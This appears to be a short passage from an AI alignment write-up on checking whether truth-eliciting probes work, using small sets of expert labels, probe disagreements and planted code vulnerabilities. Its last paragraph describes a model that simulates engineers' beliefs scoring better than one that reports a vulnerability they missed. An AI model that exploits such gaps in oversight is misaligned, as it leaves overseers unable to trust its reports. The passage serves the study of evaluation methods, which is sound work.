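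A small set of expert labels can catch the worst failures. Suppose half the claims in a dataset are true, and a method that should be right 90% of the time is instead judging claims by their political slant, so it is right only half the time. If the developer has experts label 20 random claims and requires the method to match at least 16 of those labels, the faulty method has a 0.6% chance of passing and a sound one has a 96% chance. Detecting smaller failures takes more labels. The developer would need about 110 to have an 80% chance of noticing that accuracy has fallen from 80% to 70%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

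Labeling randomly chosen patches is less useful for the company, because 110 patches would include only about two vulnerable ones. It could instead train several probes and have engineers review the patches where the probes disagree, since each of those labels is evidence for one probe and against another. It could also plant known vulnerabilities and see whether the method finds them, though the flaws engineers can think of may not resemble the ones they miss.

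None of these checks can distinguish the truth from what the experts believe, and the experts' beliefs may themselves be a salient feature. If the engineers miss a vulnerability even after an hour-long review, their label will be wrong, and a model that simulates the engineers will score better against it than a model that reports the vulnerability.
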